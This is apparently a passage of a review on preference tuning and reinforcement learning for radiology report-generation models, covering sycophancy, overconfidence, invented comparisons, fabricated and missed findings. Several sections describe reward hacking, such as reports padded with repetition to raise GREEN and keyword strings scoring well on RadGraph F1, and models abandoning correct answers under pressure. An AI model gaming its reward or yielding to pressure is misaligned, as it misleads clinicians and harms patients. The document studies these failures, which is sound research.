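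Aranya and Desai suggest that heavier tuning on human feedback might explain both traits, but they did not compare any model before and after it. One of their results counts against this explanation. LLaVA-1.5, which was trained on example answers without a preference stage, held firm on fewer than 1% of questions. The link between reliance on the image and giving way was also not statistically significant when they averaged each model's results, with only six models to compare.

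Medical SFT may contribute as well. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) put similar pressure on 16 models. On average, medical specialist models abandoned 70.5% of their correct answers, general open models 53.3% and commercial systems 43.6%. If tuning on human approval were the main cause, the commercial systems would probably have done worst, since their developers generally use such tuning extensively. But the groups differ in many other ways, including size. The rates are higher than a random set of questions would give, because Xu and colleagues selected questions on which models had already yielded to pressure.

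The clearest evidence on how preference tuning affects sycophancy comes from text models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, compared three such models on three tests, one of which had medical questions. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in four others.

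Preference tuning can make sycophancy worse. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training on pairs of better and worse answers can make text models more likely to drop a correct answer when challenged, even if the training data have nothing to do with agreeing. The effect depended on which model had written the answers, so pairs written by another AI model may teach a model more than the intended correction.

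The reward also affects how models trained with GRPO behave. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), changing the scoring instructions to emphasise a particular value instead of suppressing it increased inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points in a small text model. Adding a user profile to the prompt had a larger effect, about 7 points across 14 models. A drafting model's prompt can include similar cues, such as the referring doctor's suspected diagnosis.

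The evidence linking preference tuning to overconfidence is less direct. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) cites earlier findings that RLHF can make text models overstate their confidence, but leaves a comparison of the training stages to future work. Studies have also found overconfidence in medical VLMs. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), every model tested was more confident than its accuracy justified, and larger models were no better. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) found that medical training helped models detect tumours on brain MRI but did not make their stated confidence more reliable. Neither study isolates preference tuning as the cause.

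Tuning can also improve how a model expresses confidence, if the reward is designed for it. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that trains a model to state its confidence in a whole report or in each sentence. In a clinical evaluation, the confidence scores for whole reports matched clinicians' judgments well.

Most drafting models learn from metrics, edited text or reference reports rather than from anyone's approval. If they agree too readily with a radiologist, the cause may be supervised fine-tuning or the general-purpose model their developers started with.

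## Training against named errors: invented comparisons, false findings and missed findings

Training on a preference pair targets a specific error if the two reports differ only in that error. Researchers first tried this with invented comparisons, which are easy to find because they contain words such as "unchanged". Later methods target fabricated and omitted findings together. Several of them reduce one kind of error partly by increasing another.

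### Suppressing invented comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* describes what its researchers believe was the first use of DPO on a medical vision-language model. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) released the project's edited reports in *ReXPref-Prior*. Their model had already been trained on MIMIC-CXR to write chest X-ray reports. Its input included the indication and the comparison section where these existed, but never an earlier scan.

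To make preference pairs, the team took 20,000 training reports that contained the letters "compar". GPT-4 labelled each line of these reports by how much of it depended on an earlier exam.

| Label | Example | Edit | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Heart is enlarged" | Keep the line | 58,178 (54%) |
| Partial | "Consolidation has worsened" | Rewrite it as "Consolidation is present" | 37,591 (35%) |
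| All | "Cardiac size is unchanged" | Delete the line | 11,468 (11%) |

The team removed faulty outputs and reports with nothing left in them, leaving 19,806 pairs. In each pair, the edited report was the preferred version and the original was the dispreferred one.

The standard DPO loss counts every token equally, so it could also penalise correct sentences that happen to be in the dispreferred report. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tried giving the unedited lines a smaller weight, γ:

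weighted log-probability = log-probability of edited lines + γ × log-probability of unedited lines

Setting γ to 1 gives standard DPO, and setting it to 0 counts only the edited lines. The weight mainly affects the unedited lines after an edit, because text before the first edit cancels whatever its weight.

The table shows the results on 1,383 test studies. The accuracy scores use test reports that GPT-4 edited in the same way. A lower RadCliQ is better.

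| Model | Lines with a comparison, per report | Reports with at least one | RadGraph F1 | RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.34 | 52% | 0.192 | 1.38 |
| SFT on the edited reports | 1.28 | 56% | 0.252 | 1.00 |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 27% | 0.193 | 1.28 |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 21% | 0.176 | 1.36 |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 25% | 0.195 | 1.32 |

DPO reduced the number of lines with invented comparisons by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, while SFT on the edited reports hardly changed it. The researchers concluded that better training text is not enough and the DPO loss itself is necessary.

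Their data do not fully support this, because GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the comparisons. The team estimates that the number of lines with a comparison fell from 58,512 to 23,169, which leaves 1.17 per edited report. A model that imitated those reports perfectly would write about that many, and the SFT model wrote 1.28. SFT on fully cleaned reports might have worked much better. DPO is less affected by incomplete editing because it learns from the difference between the original and edited reports.

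Many of the remaining comparisons were in lines that had contained more than one. GPT-4 rewrote a line about a "perhaps increased opacity" compared with an earlier X-ray as "Findings show increased opacity", which still implies an earlier scan. Banerjee and colleagues also warn users of the dataset that GPT-4 occasionally deleted more information than it should have.

The counts in the table are estimates too. Software counted every sentence that contained one of 43 word fragments, including "new", "more" and "lower", so a mention of the right lower lobe would count as a comparison. When radiologists checked 165 drafts, the software's count matched theirs for 135, was too high for 22 and too low for 8. The radiologists' counts fell from 0.97 lines per report before tuning to between 0.30 and 0.52 after DPO, a reduction by a factor of 1.9 to 3.2, which is smaller than the software's estimate.

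SFT had by far the best accuracy scores. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that it benefited from training on reports that mention earlier exams, which tend to describe harder cases. Some of the gain may only reflect wording closer to the reference reports, since BLEU-1 also rose, from 0.25 to 0.33. The radiologists found about as many serious errors in the SFT model's drafts as in the original model's.

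### What a reading of 33 studies can show

For each of 33 studies, a radiologist or a radiology resident read one draft from each of the five models, in random order and without knowing which model had written it. They looked for clinically significant differences from the original report. The original model's drafts had at least one such difference in 21 of the 33 studies (64%), the same rate as standard DPO. The rate was 61% after SFT, 70% with γ at 0, and 85% (28 studies) with γ at 0.5.

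The rise from 21 to 28 is less certain than it looks. Both models drafted reports for the same 33 patients, so the right test depends on how many drafts got worse and how many got better, but the paper gives only the totals. If the models had drafted reports for separate groups of 33 patients, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

| Drafts that gained a serious error | Drafts that lost one | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
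|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 1 | 3.9% |
| 9 | 2 | 6.5% |
| 12 | 5 | 14% |

The result is significant at the usual 5% level only if tuning fixed no more than one draft, so the reading alone can't establish that γ = 0.5 made the model less accurate. In the full test set, RadGraph F1 on the unedited reports also fell, from 0.200 to 0.175, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The setting therefore probably reduced accuracy, but by an unknown amount.

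The weight γ may not be the cause. If lowering it gradually changed the model, the results for 0.5 should lie between those for 0 and 1, but the 0.5 model had the fewest comparisons and the most errors of the three. The team saved each model every 2,000 training steps and picked the version that ranked best on accuracy and comparisons combined, so the three models may also have had different amounts of training.

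The rate stayed at 64% under standard DPO, but that doesn't prove tuning was harmless either. With samples this small, the true rate could have risen or fallen by about 23 percentage points.

### Pairs that contain both false and missed findings

An editor can remove an invented comparison by deleting a few words, without seeing the image. Fabricated and omitted findings can't be identified from the wording alone. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *RRG-DPO*, looked for examples of these two errors in reports on other patients.

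They used the radiologist's report as the preferred one. To find a dispreferred report, software retrieved the 20 training reports closest to it in meaning. CheXbert then marked which of its 14 labels applied to each, and the software chose the report whose labels differed most from the preferred report's. It measured the difference as the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (labels in both reports / labels in either report)

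For the patient with the new central line, the labels would be support devices, pleural effusion and pneumothorax. A similar report with pneumonia instead of pneumothorax shares two of the four labels across both reports, so its distance is 0.5. If it were used as the dispreferred report, its errors would be one false finding, the pneumonia, and one missed finding, the pneumothorax.

Much of a dispreferred report chosen this way is still true of the patient. Lowering the probability of the whole text would discourage those correct sentences as well. Liu and colleagues therefore made a third version by deleting the sentences whose labels conflicted with the preferred report. If a, b and c are the gains in log-probability, compared with the model before tuning, for the preferred, dispreferred and trimmed reports, the loss with their settings is:

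−log σ(0.3 × (a − b) − max(0, −a) − 0.1 × max(0, −c))

The second term penalises the model if the preferred report becomes less likely, and the third does the same for the trimmed report. Standard DPO has neither term. Suppose the preferred report loses 1 unit and the dispreferred one loses 6. Without the added terms, the loss would be 0.20. The second term raises it to 0.47, so training pushes harder to make the preferred report more likely again.

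They tuned four chest X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR and two chest CT models on CT-RATE, a set of about 25,700 scans. CheXbert precision is the share of a draft's labels that the reference report also has, so fabrications lower it. Recall is the share of the reference's labels that the draft includes, so omissions lower it. The last column estimates false labels per 100 labels in the reference reports as 100 × recall × (1/precision − 1). It is approximate because precision and recall are averages over reports.

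| Model | Scan | Precision | Recall | False labels per 100 in the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | X-ray | 0.347 → 0.405 | 0.258 → 0.364 | 49 → 53 |
| EKAGen | X-ray | 0.456 → 0.462 | 0.367 → 0.487 | 44 → 57 |
| PromptMRG | X-ray | 0.504 → 0.508 | 0.507 → 0.516 | 50 → 50 |
| R2GenGPT | X-ray | 0.398 → 0.409 | 0.265 → 0.296 | 40 → 43 |
| CT2Rep | CT | 0.206 → 0.275 | 0.073 → 0.232 | 28 → 61 |
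| 3D-CT-GPT | CT | 0.335 → 0.342 | 0.197 → 0.263 | 39 → 51 |

Both measures improved for every model. Liu and colleagues describe this as a reduction in both false positives and false negatives, which is right for false negatives. But most of the tuned models also reported more findings overall, and about half or more of those were still false. For EKAGen, tuning added roughly 12 correct labels and 13 false ones per 100. A radiologist checking the drafts would have fewer missed findings to add but more false ones to delete.

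The choice of dispreferred report mattered a great deal. Tuning EKAGen with standard DPO and random reports from other patients lowered precision to 0.413 and recall to 0.360. Using similar reports with conflicting labels instead raised recall to 0.459, but precision still fell slightly, to 0.441. Adding the two penalties raised precision above its level before tuning.

CheXbert was used both to select the pairs and to score the results, so the gains may partly reflect what this one labeller can detect. EKAGen's CheXbert F1 rose from 0.380 to 0.443, while its RadGraph F1, which was not used to choose the pairs, rose only from 0.201 to 0.207. A conference reviewer objected that Liu and colleagues had not analysed the drafts against the images. They replied that they too had noticed apparent false findings that might be real but missing from the reference reports. Another reviewer asked about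 newer models, such as MAIRA-2, which the researchers left to future work.

### Weighting pairs by clinical relevance

In *MMedPO*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2024) argued that preference pairs teach a model little when the wrong answer is absurd, such as a gallstone in the lung. They gave clinically relevant pairs more weight.

Half of the preference pairs contain a correct and an incorrect report for the same image. The model writes several reports, and GPT-4o picks the one that conflicts most clearly with the radiologist's report. If none is wrong enough, GPT-4o inserts errors into the radiologist's report. The other half pair the correct report with the original image and an altered copy. MedKLIP finds the area that seems to show disease, and software covers it with random noise. Training then makes the correct report more likely with the original image than with the altered one, which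 teaches the model to use the diseased area. The usual derivation of DPO doesn't strictly apply to these pairs, because it requires both reports to describe the same image.

For the text pairs, several medical language models set the weight by taking turns scoring the wrong report from 0 to 1 for clinical relevance, without access to the image. Each can accept the previous score or replace it. If the scores still differ after five rounds, the software averages them. For the image pairs, the weight comes from MedKLIP's confidence in the area it found. The software rescales all the weights and limits them to between 0.75 and 1.25, then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by its weight, so no pair counts more than 1.67 times as much as another.

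Zhu and colleagues trained LLaVA-Med on 1,600 pairs from MIMIC-CXR and tested it on 200 reports. MMedPO raised the average BLEU score from 10.3 to 12.9 out of 100, compared with 11.2 for standard DPO. SFT alone reached 12.4, and SFT followed by MMedPO reached 13.3. On this dataset, the weighting raised the average score only from 6.55 to 6.58 for the text pairs and from 7.17 to 7.24 for the image pairs. Its gains were much larger on IU X-Ray, a smaller public collection.

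The researchers describe these results as better factual accuracy, but they scored the reports only with BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which all compare wording. The scores therefore don't show whether fabrications or omissions became less common.

### Making the preference depend on the image

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, combined careful text editing with a second image. They call the method DPO-Clin. It builds each training example in four steps:

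1. A language model extracts the medical terms from the model's draft and the radiologist's report, and marks each as present or absent. Software matches the terms and lists those that are extra, missing or marked the wrong way round.
2. GPT-4o uses this list to correct the draft while keeping its style. The corrected draft is the preferred report and the original draft the dispreferred one.
3. Software searches the training data for another patient whose report agrees with the uncorrected draft, and picks the X-ray that looks most like the first patient's.
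4. For the second X-ray, the preference is reversed, so the original draft becomes the preferred report.

In the central line example, the second X-ray would come from a patient with a line, an effusion and a real opacity at the right lung base, but no pneumothorax. The pneumonia fabricated in the draft would be a correct finding for this patient.

The total loss is the sum of the DPO losses for the two images. If tuning shifts the model towards one of the reports regardless of the image, the loss falls for one X-ray and rises by more for the other. The lowest total such a model can reach is 2 × 0.693 = 1.386, which is where training starts. To get below that, the model has to respond to a difference between the images.

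DPO-Clin also uses terms that the model generated correctly in its draft but with low confidence. Software replaces each with the model's second choice to make another dispreferred report. After training, the average uncertainty of correct terms fell from 0.514 to 0.282. The researchers did not report the same figure for incorrect terms, so the model may have become more confident about those too.

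Hu and colleagues trained on MIMIC-CXR and compared the three methods on the same two models.

| Method | R2GenGPT, CheXbert F1 | R2GenGPT, RadGraph F1 | RADAR, CheXbert F1 | RADAR, RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.389 | 0.260 | 0.460 | 0.346 |
| RRG-DPO | 0.415 | 0.275 | 0.473 | 0.356 |
| MMedPO | 0.420 | 0.281 | 0.478 | 0.356 |
| DPO-Clin | 0.437 | 0.297 | 0.490 | 0.372 |

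DPO-Clin's developers made this comparison, but it suggests that MMedPO improves medical content as well as wording. DPO-Clin's advantage also held on IU X-Ray, which they used only for testing.

Most of the improvement came from the edited text. On R2GenGPT, standard DPO with the same text pairs raised CheXbert F1 to 0.420, which was about two-thirds of the total gain. When GPT-4o rewrote drafts without the list of errors, training on those pairs made RADAR slightly worse. Using the radiologists' original reports as the preferred versions raised the word-overlap scores but lost most of the gain in RadGraph F1.

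The software sorts errors into extra and missing terms to build the pairs, but Hu and colleagues report only combined scores. An F1 score can rise because a model fabricates less, omits less, or makes fewer errors of one kind but more of the other.

### When fewer missed findings mean more false ones

Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*. They started from the problem that reference reports omit some findings. Two radiologists reviewed chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection, and the team counted a finding as present if either radiologist thought it probably was. By this generous standard, the original reports left out an enlarged heart in 14 of 32 cases, atelectasis in 21 of 55 and a pleural effusion in 16 of 142.

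The team made preference pairs by editing a model's draft into two versions, one that mentions a particular finding and one that doesn't. If the reference report mentions the finding, the first version is preferred. If it doesn't, in ordinary DPO the second version is preferred, which teaches the model to repeat the radiologist's omissions.

Their method, PU-DPO, corrects for this using an estimate, α, of the share of all images that show the finding:

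loss = α × (loss for preferring "mention", on reported cases) + (loss for preferring "leave out", on all images) − α × (loss for preferring "leave out", on reported cases)

Suppose 30 of 100 patients have an effusion but only 20 of their reports mention it. The second term pushes the model to leave out the effusion for all 100 patients, including those 30. The third term uses the 20 reported cases to estimate how much of that push comes from the 30, and subtracts it. This works if the unreported effusions look like the reported ones.

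The next table shows how often models missed three findings (effusion, atelectasis and an enlarged heart) and how often they reported one that the reference report ruled out.

| Model and test data | Error | Before tuning | SFT | DPO | PU-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad, MIMIC-CXR | Missed | 32.2% | 35.2% | 22.8% | 17.5% |
| | False | 6.5% | 5.6% | 8.7% | 11.2% |
| MedGemma, MIMIC-CXR | Missed | 16.7% | 37.2% | 13.9% | 12.6% |
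| | False | 12.2% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| LLaVA-Rad, CheXpert | Missed | 27.4% | 34.2% | 22.7% | 20.7% |
| | False | 11.0% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 18.3% |
| MedGemma, CheXpert | Missed | 18.4% | 34.2% | 17.3% | 15.1% |
| | False | 12.8% | 13.0% | 15.1% | 16.5% |

On MIMIC-CXR, PU-DPO cut LLaVA-Rad's missed findings by about 15 percentage points and raised its false findings by about 5, so the model became better at distinguishing patients with a finding from those without. On CheXpert, missed findings fell by almost the same amount as false findings rose for both models, so tuning mainly made them more likely to report a finding. SFT usually made the models less likely to report one, with many more missed findings and, in three of the four cases, fewer false findings.

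The exchange is more worthwhile when the finding is common. If LLaVA-Rad's MIMIC-CXR rates applied to 1,000 patients and 200 of them had the finding, PU-DPO would catch about 29 more cases and add 38 false reports. If only 50 had it, PU-DPO would catch 7 more cases and add 45 false reports. That might still be worthwhile for a pneumothorax, but probably not for mild atelectasis.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that the correction recovered more omitted findings than ordinary DPO on 500 studies that five radiologists had reviewed, but the sample was too small for firm conclusions. The correction did not help with enlarged hearts, where the unreported cases differed from the reported ones, perhaps because radiologists tend to leave out mild enlargement. This difference violates the method's main assumption.

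Editing the pairs can cause similar side effects. When GPT-4 deleted "Cardiac size is unchanged" for Banerjee and colleagues, the preferred report no longer mentioned the heart. If the heart was enlarged, training on the pair rewarded an omission. GPT-4 had no image, so it could not replace the line with a description of the heart's size. About a tenth of the lines in that dataset were deletions of this kind, but the radiologists did not count omissions separately, so the effect of these deletions is unknown.

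Claims that tuning reduces omissions are also hard to verify by hand. In Schwartz and colleagues' reading of MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Rad drafts, the two radiologists' rankings by number of omissions had a Kendall's tau of only 0.39. Detecting a modest improvement would take far more than 33 studies.

### Supplying the earlier scan instead

Giving the model the earlier scan is a simpler way to reduce invented comparisons. Training with earlier scans roughly halved MAIRA-2's rate of invented comparisons, even when researchers withheld those scans after training. DPO had a similar effect on Banerjee and colleagues' model, but the models, patients and counting methods differ too much to say which approach works better.

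However, giving a model the earlier scan is more useful to a doctor, because the model can then report that an effusion has grown, which may change the treatment. DPO with Banerjee and colleagues' pairs discourages all comparisons, including true ones, so their model would be a poor choice for a hospital that can supply earlier scans.

Preference tuning is more useful for patients who have no earlier scan or whose scan the software can't retrieve. Even then, developers should fix the input first. Banerjee and colleagues gave their model the comparison section without the scan it referred to, which also led MAIRA-2 to invent comparisons. Leaving that section out when the scan is unavailable is free and requires no training.

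A model that has to write reports both with and without an earlier scan would need preference pairs for both cases. The preferred report would describe the change when the input includes the earlier scan, and only the current image when it doesn't. This is the same idea as DPO-Clin's reversed preference, with the earlier scan replacing the second patient's X-ray. None of the five preference-tuning teams tested it.

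## Training toward an automatic score

Developers can train the model to raise an automatic score instead of targeting specific errors, which someone would have to choose in advance. This requires only the reference reports that hospitals already have, with no editor and no new work from radiologists. The main risk is reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

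### Ranking a model's own reports

For CheXalign, Hein and colleagues used either GREEN or the general-purpose BERTScore to rank four reports by the same model, then paired the best with the worst. They tuned the eight-billion-parameter CheXagent with five algorithms on 80,000 examples from MIMIC-CXR. They tuned the newer, smaller CheXagent-2 with only DPO, on 148,000 examples.

A higher GREEN score is weak evidence of improvement when GREEN was also used to choose the training pairs. Hein and colleagues therefore relied mainly on CheXbert F1, which was not used in training. The table gives the average of four versions of CheXbert F1, which use either 5 or 14 labels and either pool the labels or weight them equally.

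| Model and algorithm | GREEN, pairs ranked by GREEN | CheXbert F1, pairs ranked by GREEN | CheXbert F1, pairs ranked by BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent before tuning | 0.249 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| DPO | 0.325 | 0.514 | 0.537 |
| Length-controlled DPO | 0.320 | 0.481 | 0.530 |
| IPO | 0.326 | 0.493 | 0.538 |
| KTO | 0.328 | 0.517 | 0.546 |
| ORPO | 0.322 | 0.515 | 0.531 |
| CheXagent-2 before tuning | 0.326 | 0.551 | 0.551 |
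| DPO | 0.387 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

All five algorithms raised CheXagent's GREEN score by about 30%, and CheXbert F1 rose too. BERTScore produced better pairs than GREEN with every algorithm, even though GREEN agrees better with radiologists. Hein and colleagues suggest that reward hacking was a bigger problem with GREEN. For CheXagent-2, GREEN produced the better pairs, and pairs ranked by BERTScore left the average unchanged.

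Some of CheXagent's gain may come from how the team generated the test reports, which was to pick each token at random in proportion to its probability. Tuning tends to concentrate probability on fewer wordings, which makes the output less random. Reducing the randomness directly might have helped the untuned model as well. For CheXagent-2, the team always used the most probable token, and the gain was much smaller. Only one of the four versions of CheXbert F1 rose significantly.

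The averages also hide losses on individual findings. With GREEN pairs, CheXagent-2's F1 rose from 0.284 to 0.325 for pneumonia but fell from 0.330 to 0.255 for fractures. With BERTScore pairs, F1 fell to 0.066 for pneumonia and from 0.235 to 0.127 for consolidation. BERTScore rewards typical wording, so the model may have stopped mentioning these findings, but an F1 score cannot show whether it omitted them or reported them in the wrong patients.

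### Longer reports for a higher score

Each algorithm has settings, such as β in DPO, that developers choose by comparing trained models on a validation set. When Hein and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest GREEN score, DPO lengthened CheXagent's reports from an average of 56 words to 140. The radiologists' reports averaged 58. Most of the extra text repeated or paraphrased earlier statements.

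Training greatly amplified the 7% difference in length between the preferred and dispreferred reports, and GREEN's double counting favoured the repetition. The team responded with a length-controlled score:

LC-GREEN = GREEN / max(words in the draft / words in the reference, 1)

Suppose the draft for the patient with the central line has 30 words, as many as the reference, and a GREEN score of 0.67. Its LC-GREEN is also 0.67. A version that repeats its correct findings has 50 words and a higher GREEN score of 0.80, but its LC-GREEN is only 0.80 / (50/30) = 0.48.

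| Algorithm | Words per report, settings chosen by GREEN | Words per report, settings chosen by LC-GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent before tuning | 56 | 56 |
| DPO | 140 | 69 |
| Length-controlled DPO | 112 | 54 |
| IPO | 100 | 58 |
| KTO | 71 | 56 |
| ORPO | 63 | 63 |
| CheXagent-2 before tuning | 47 | 47 |
| DPO | 61 | 55 |

The team used LC-GREEN only to choose among settings. Making new pairs with it would have taken too much computing power, so the team still trained the models on pairs that slightly favoured longer reports. Even with the better settings, length explains part of DPO's gain. On CheXpert Plus, DPO raised CheXagent's GREEN score by 30% but its LC-GREEN score by only 10%. KTO's gain is more convincing, because KTO raised GREEN by 37% and LC-GREEN by 31%, and it did not lengthen the reports on the validation set.

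LC-GREEN penalises a thorough draft when the radiologist's report is brief. In Lim and colleagues' Seoul study, the radiologists' reports had a median length of five words. Against a five-word reference, a 20-word draft would lose three-quarters of its score even if every word were true.

### A better report that still calls the heart "stable"

Hein and colleagues present one X-ray as an example of what tuning achieved. The radiologist's report described small effusions on both sides and a mildly enlarged heart. The untuned CheXagent-2 missed the effusions and wrongly reported that the lungs were clear apart from one opacity. The version tuned with GREEN corrected both errors. But it also called the heart "enlarged but stable", although it had received no earlier scan for comparison. The untuned draft contained the same kind of invented comparison.

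GREEN and BERTScore compare the generated report with a reference report and do not use the model's input. Training toward them therefore does not consistently discourage references to prior exams that the model was not given, the error that Banerjee and colleagues reduced with edited preference pairs.

A board-certified radiologist colour-coded the statements in only 18 draft reports, six for each of three X-rays that the team had picked as interesting. In the second case, tuning with GREEN removed a false opacity from CheXagent-2's draft, but the new draft ruled out pneumothorax and pleural effusion twice each. The researchers acknowledge that the work needs a larger reader study.

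### Using the score directly as a reward

Since 2025, more teams have used GRPO, which needs an immediate score for every new report, so speed affects the choice of reward. *EditGRPO* (2025) notes that GREEN agrees better with human evaluations than other metrics but does not use it as a reward because running a language model as the judge is slow and expensive.

In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) compared four faster rewards. They first trained RadVLM, a chest X-ray model with eight billion parameters, by SFT on more than a million image-text pairs. They then ran GRPO on about 154,000 prompts, with eight reports for each. Their main reward was RadCliQ with its sign reversed, since a lower RadCliQ is better. The other three were BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and GLEU, which counts shared runs of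 words, like BLEU. In the table, CheXbert F1 pools all 14 labels.

| Reward | Characters per report | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 207 | 0.490 | 0.190 | 0.291 | 1.14 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 0.570 | 0.258 | 0.327 | 0.86 |
| BERTScore | 206 | 0.565 | 0.239 | 0.331 | 0.93 |
| GLEU | 209 | 0.560 | 0.253 | 0.337 | 0.92 |
| RadGraph F1 | 93 | 0.341 | 0.201 | 0.235 | 1.20 |

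Rewarding RadGraph F1 cut the reports to less than half their length and made every other score worse. A likely reason is that a few safe statements, such as "no pneumothorax", match the reference often enough to earn a fair score, while each further statement risks a mismatch. RadCliQ combines RadGraph F1 with other measures, which seems to have prevented a similar decline. Rewarding RadCliQ also shortened the reports, by 17%, but they matched more of the radiologists' findings.

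The gain in GREEN is useful evidence because GREEN was not a reward. Repetition is unlikely to explain the gain, since the RadCliQ version's reports became shorter. The improvement was smaller when all 14 labels counted equally, from 0.305 to 0.334. The tuned model still trailed CheXagent-2 and LLaVA-Rad on that measure, which suggests that it remained weak on less common findings.

A second experiment shows that choosing a model by RadCliQ alone can favor one that identifies fewer findings correctly. Gundersen and colleagues applied the same reward to Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, without any SFT on X-ray reports. Its RadCliQ improved from 1.67 to 1.05, better than the 1.14 that RadVLM reached through SFT. But its GREEN score was 0.258, compared with RadVLM's 0.291, and its CheXbert F1 with equally weighted labels was 0.223, compared with 0.305.

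A version of RadVLM trained to write out its reasoning before the report scored about the same as the version that wrote the report directly, and it took longer to run.

### Rewarding correct labels

In a March 2026 study of how efficient and effective reinforcement learning is, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general-purpose model with three billion parameters, on MIMIC-CXR, first by SFT and then by reinforcement learning. They used CheXbert F1 itself as the reward and later added a small bonus for shared wording. The table's estimate of false labels uses the same approximation as the earlier one for RRG-DPO.

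| Training | Precision | Recall | CheXbert F1 | False labels per 100 in the references | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.441 | 0.386 | 0.385 | 49 | – |
| Standard GRPO, all data | 0.503 | 0.576 | 0.507 | 57 | 0.261 |
| With extra weight on diagnostic words, all data | 0.519 | 0.576 | 0.516 | 53 | 0.311 |
| With extra weight on diagnostic words, 20% of data | 0.493 | 0.614 | 0.516 | 63 | 0.258 |

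The model trained on 20% of the data reached the same F1 as the one trained on all of it. The researchers favoured images that had produced differing diagnoses, which cut the share of images whose reports all earned the same reward from 35.5% to 16.9%.

The models had equal F1 scores but wrote different reports. The one trained on less data included more of the radiologists' findings but also about 10 more false labels per 100, and its GREEN score was 0.053 lower. Compared with SFT, it added about 23 correct labels and 14 false ones. A radiologist editing its drafts would have many fewer omissions to fix but more findings to delete.

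Reporting a finding that is probably absent can raise the expected F1 score, so the reward encourages it. For example, a model with an F1 of 0.5 that gives pneumonia a 30% probability raises its expected score by reporting it, even though the report will be wrong 70% of the time.

The comparison with SFT also favors reinforcement learning, because Lu and colleagues kept the language model frozen during SFT, training only the image encoder and the adapter, but trained everything during reinforcement learning. Some of the gain may come from adjusting more of the model. Without the wording bonus, the BLEU-4 score was about half that of the SFT model (0.046 compared with 0.094), which suggests much less natural, or at least much less familiar, phrasing. Adding the bonus in the second phase raised the score to 0.097 with no loss of F1.

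### Keeping the training stable

*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, July 2026) uses BLEU-4, which compares runs of up to four words, as its reward. This choice looks unpromising because BLEU ranked reports no better than guessing in Schwartz and colleagues' tests.

The team also tried the two clinical scores. Training with CheXpert F1, which uses an older labeller for the same 14 findings, always collapsed early. The scores of four reports on the same X-ray varied widely, so each update depended heavily on chance. Lu and colleagues trained successfully with a similar reward, perhaps because they used eight reports per image and larger batches.

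RadGraph F1 had a different weakness, in that it could score repeated keywords above readable text. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a readable draft scores 0.50, while a string of repeated keywords beginning "lungs lungs clear clear" scores 0.75. BLEU-4 scores the readable draft higher, at 0.167 against 0.029. Rewarding RadGraph F1 raised CheXpert F1 only from 0.474 to 0.480, while rewarding BLEU-4 raised it to 0.506.

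A word-matching reward can improve medical content because GRPO only compares reports by the same model on the same image. These reports share a style, so those closer to the radiologist's wording often have more accurate findings too. Before reinforcement learning, 76% of reports were on the same side of their group's average in both BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1. The same report out of four scored highest on both metrics for 62% of images, compared with 25% expected by chance if there were no ties.

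The model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A separate classifier first detected findings in the X-ray, and software added them to the prompt. After SFT, the team ran reinforcement learning on only 10,000 MIMIC-CXR reports, because one pass through all 271,000 training examples would have taken about five days on their eight processors. They left out very short reports.

The researchers changed GRPO in two ways to prevent collapse. Standard GRPO uses one weight, β, for the penalty that keeps the model close to its frozen reference copy. Their version adjusts β for each report from a base of 0.10. It lowers β to as little as 0.05 for a better-than-average report whose wording the reference model was uncertain about, which leaves room for useful new behaviour. For a worse-than-average report, β rises with that uncertainty to as much as 0.12. The second change is that every three passes through the data, the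 software resets both the model and its reference copy to the version that has scored best on validation data, which removes the built-up penalty and discards any recent deterioration.

| Training | Precision | Recall | CheXpert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.526 | 0.431 | 0.474 | 0.220 |
| REVA-PO | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.506 | 0.246 |
| With a constant β | 0.528 | 0.448 | 0.484 | 0.239 |
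| Without resets | 0.530 | 0.439 | 0.481 | 0.241 |
| Without the penalty | 0.522 | 0.416 | 0.463 | 0.235 |

Without the penalty, rewards fell towards zero early in training, and CheXpert F1 ended lower than it had been after SFT. Without resets, training collapsed after about 6,000 steps. Developers therefore cannot leave reinforcement learning unattended, because a model saved at the wrong moment could be worse than the one they started with.

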